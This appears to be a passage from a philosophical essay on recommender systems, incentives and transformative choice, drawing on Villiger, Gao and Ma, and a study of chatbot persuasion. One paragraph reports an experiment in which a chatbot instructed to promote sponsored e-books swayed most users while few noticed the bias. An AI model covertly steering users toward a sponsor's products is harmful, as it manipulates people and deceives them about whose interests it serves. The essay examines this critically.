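Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that artificial intelligence cannot make transformative choices rational, even if it is free of bias. He considers a proposed system that would use personal data, such as emails and social media posts, to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. A similar system might advise someone on parenthood based on how often they watch baby videos. But how often they watch them predicts nothing without a generalisation about how people who watch such videos feel about being parents.

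Villiger sees a dilemma, because the advice draws either on other people's experience of parenthood or on the user's own values about something else. A "digital twin", a chatbot that imitates the user as a parent, would not solve the problem, because it has never been a parent. He doubts that talking to it would be better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like the user.

The dilemma does not seem decisive. Patients reasonably rely on what happened to other patients, and Dougherty and colleagues would say that prospective parents can likewise rely on what happened to other parents. Villiger's stronger point is that even a perfect prediction would not tell people how much weight to give their present and future preferences. Ana would still have to decide that even if an adviser gave her the whole table.

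Advice is also a problem if it comes from the system making the offer. Villiger points out that a recommender can improve its predictions by changing users to fit them. People tend to grow fonder of things they see often, so if a service keeps recommending one kind of film, its prediction that the user will like it may eventually come true. A prediction that comes true this way is not necessarily a good reason to accept the offer.

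### Inference from the offerer's incentives

Ana can learn something from the fact that the service chose to make an offer. Suppose 60 per cent of the offers it could make would be good for her and 40 per cent would be bad, but the bad ones bring more viewing, so it shows them three times as often. The probability that an offer she receives is good is then:

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.6 / 1.8 = 1/3

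Someone who knows nothing else about an offer should expect it to be bad, which gives her a reason to refuse it. That reason would apply equally if her preferences never changed.

Whether she should accept also depends on how much she could gain or lose. If a good offer gains her one point and a bad one loses her one, accepting loses her a third of a point on average. If a good offer gains her three points and a bad one still loses her one, accepting gains her a third of a point on average. She may also be able to check an offer first, for example by reading reviews. If she could gain or lose one point, checking is better than refusing outright as long as the effort takes away less than a third of a point.

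In *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, Gao and Ma (2026) model a platform that earns more from a risky product than from a safe one and knows whether the risky one is good. Consumers can accept its recommendation, reject it or pay to check. If the platform can commit to a policy, it recommends some bad products, but few enough that accepting is, on average, no worse than rejecting, so nobody rejects a recommendation without checking it first.

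A platform like this would not let its offers become as bad as those in the one-third example with equal stakes, because its users would stop accepting them without checking. The example fits a service whose users don't think about its incentives, much like the users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of behavioural manipulation.

Making offers easier to check may not help. In Gao and Ma's model, a platform that can commit to a policy limits its bad recommendations partly to keep people from checking. If checking becomes so easy that people who were close to checking now do it anyway, the platform has less reason to hold back and may recommend more bad products to those who still trust it. This can happen when some consumers are sophisticated and others naive. If the platform can't commit to a policy, easier checking never increases false recommendations.

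Users may not notice that a system is favouring some options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue with a fifth of the titles randomly marked as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent chose one, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. With a warning and labels on the sponsored books, the figure was still 55.5 per cent, not a statistically significant difference.

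The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was bad for people. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, and people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. But a real company might promote whatever earns it the most. Users can tell little from the conversation itself, so to judge an offer, they have to start with how the service makes its money.

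### When an extra option does harm

One defence of the service is that it only gives Ana more options, but extra options can make a person worse off. The simplest theory of choice rules this out because a person can ignore an extra option. It assumes that ignoring the option takes no time or effort and that people never choose badly. In practice, comparing options takes time, and resisting temptation can be unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. An option can do harm even when it isn't tempting. A difficult computer game may be less fun if the player can always see a shortcut past every enemy, even if the player never takes it.

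What a system offers, and when, probably matters more than how many options it gives people. The psychologist Barry Schwartz has argued that having many options leaves people less satisfied, partly because they think about everything they passed up, but other studies have often failed to find this effect.

John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* imagines an extreme case in which superintelligent machines give adults enormous powers, including the power to alter their own minds, and nobody may force a cure on a person who has ruined himself in a rash moment. One could object to this world without wanting to ban such powers, because it can be wrong to offer someone a thing that they should be free to seek out for themselves. If people had to study neuroscience for years before they could alter their own brains, the effort would deter most rash decisions and teach them about the risks. Handing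 them the power ready-made removes that protection.

Ana was always free to look for a film. The service saved her the effort and made its offer when she was likely to accept. Leaving the films in its library until she searched for them would not have restricted her freedom. However, a company that held back offers for people's own good could also hold back helpful ones, such as the recommendations that led Ellie House to question her sexuality. Ana could make that decision herself by turning off recommendations and searching for films instead, if the service allows it.

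### Refusing in order to steer the system

Each refusal also gives the system information, so a user might turn down something she would enjoy to get better offers later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out when this is worthwhile. In its model, the user's reflective side decides whether to start watching an item, and her impulsive side determines how long she watches. Items are either useful or tempting. All users watch tempting items for longer, but some get more value from useful ones. The algorithm is designed to maximise viewing, and it infers which kind of user it has from what she accepts and skips.

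If enough users prefer useful items and would skip tempting ones, the algorithm recommends useful items from the start. The harder case is a user whose tastes are in the minority. She can accept a tempting item at every step, worth *a* each time, or skip one, get nothing for that step, and then receive useful items worth *b* each. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, skipping is better when:

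γb / (1 − γ) > a / (1 − γ), which means γ > a/b

In the model, a person looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so someone with a γ of 0.8 looks five steps ahead. Skipping the tempting items is worthwhile for her if she looks more than b/(b − a) steps ahead. Otherwise, she accepts them and the algorithm keeps supplying them.

A button for showing lack of interest, which takes a little effort to press, can make this easier. She can press it and still watch the tempting item some of the time, so she gives up less to make her tastes known. The table assumes that a useful item is worth 10, that people watch tempting items for twice as long as useful ones, and that pressing the button subtracts 1.

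| Value of a tempting item | Steps she must look ahead without the button | Steps with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

A user finds steering hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the useful one, but that is also when she loses least at each step by not steering. The losses still add up if she uses the service for years.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Ana's case breaks the assumption of fixed interests. If the service offered her a mixed evening because she had refused a full evening of video, her refusal helped it find a step she would accept rather than steering it towards what she valued.

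### What refusing everything would cost

A user could refuse every personalised offer, which would keep her safe from manipulation but also lose her the good offers. If the system in the one-third example showed good and bad offers equally often, with equal stakes, accepting them all would gain her 0.2 points per offer, while refusing them all would gain her nothing. Refusing everything would also prevent changes to her tastes that she might welcome.

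Some people deliberately seek such changes. Ammann's Daniel, who sets out to appreciate jazz, aspires to a value he doesn't yet hold, so he can't fully explain what is good about jazz, and his present enjoyment doesn't justify the effort. He still seems reasonable, because he has some sense of what he is looking for, his understanding improves as he listens, and he can stop if it comes to nothing. Paul's problem is less severe for him because he doesn't have to judge the value of the whole change in advance. Aspiration, like drift, can proceed by small steps, but Daniel knows which way he is trying to go, and someone who is drifting does not.

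Caution can also be status quo bias, a preference for things just because they are already that way. Ana could test herself by imagining she had grown up watching video every evening and a librarian was trying to interest her in novels. If she would want the librarian to succeed, she probably values reading for more than its familiarity. If she would want to be left alone then too, she may just be defending whichever habit came first. Her ratings alone can't settle this, because she rates whichever of the two habits she has three points above the other.

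A person can refuse to change for reasons other than status quo bias. In a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring in just that way, and was happy. She asks how to judge whether he chose rightly. His later happiness doesn't show that refusing would have been a mistake, because he had objected to becoming that kind of person, not just to something unfamiliar.

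### When a refusal is unreasonable

Suppose Carla has told the librarian that she would like to enjoy novels, and he recommends a book of short stories. He gains nothing if she wastes her time, other borrowers who started out like her say they are glad they tried the stories, and she can return the book tomorrow. If she refuses only because she doesn't usually read, she is being unreasonable. She doesn't need to know exactly how the stories will affect her.

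Carla's refusal would be easier to defend if the library judged the librarian by how many books he lends, or if the borrowers who praise the stories had all given up things she still cares about. It also matters whether she could still want to stop after trying the stories, since being able to return the book is little protection if she will no longer want to.

Ana has more reason for caution, because the service profits from her viewing and she can't see what happened to similar users. But that doesn't justify refusing every film. The service's motives are a poor reason to skip a documentary it offers if a friend who knows her tastes independently recommends it and one evening with it is unlikely to change her habits.
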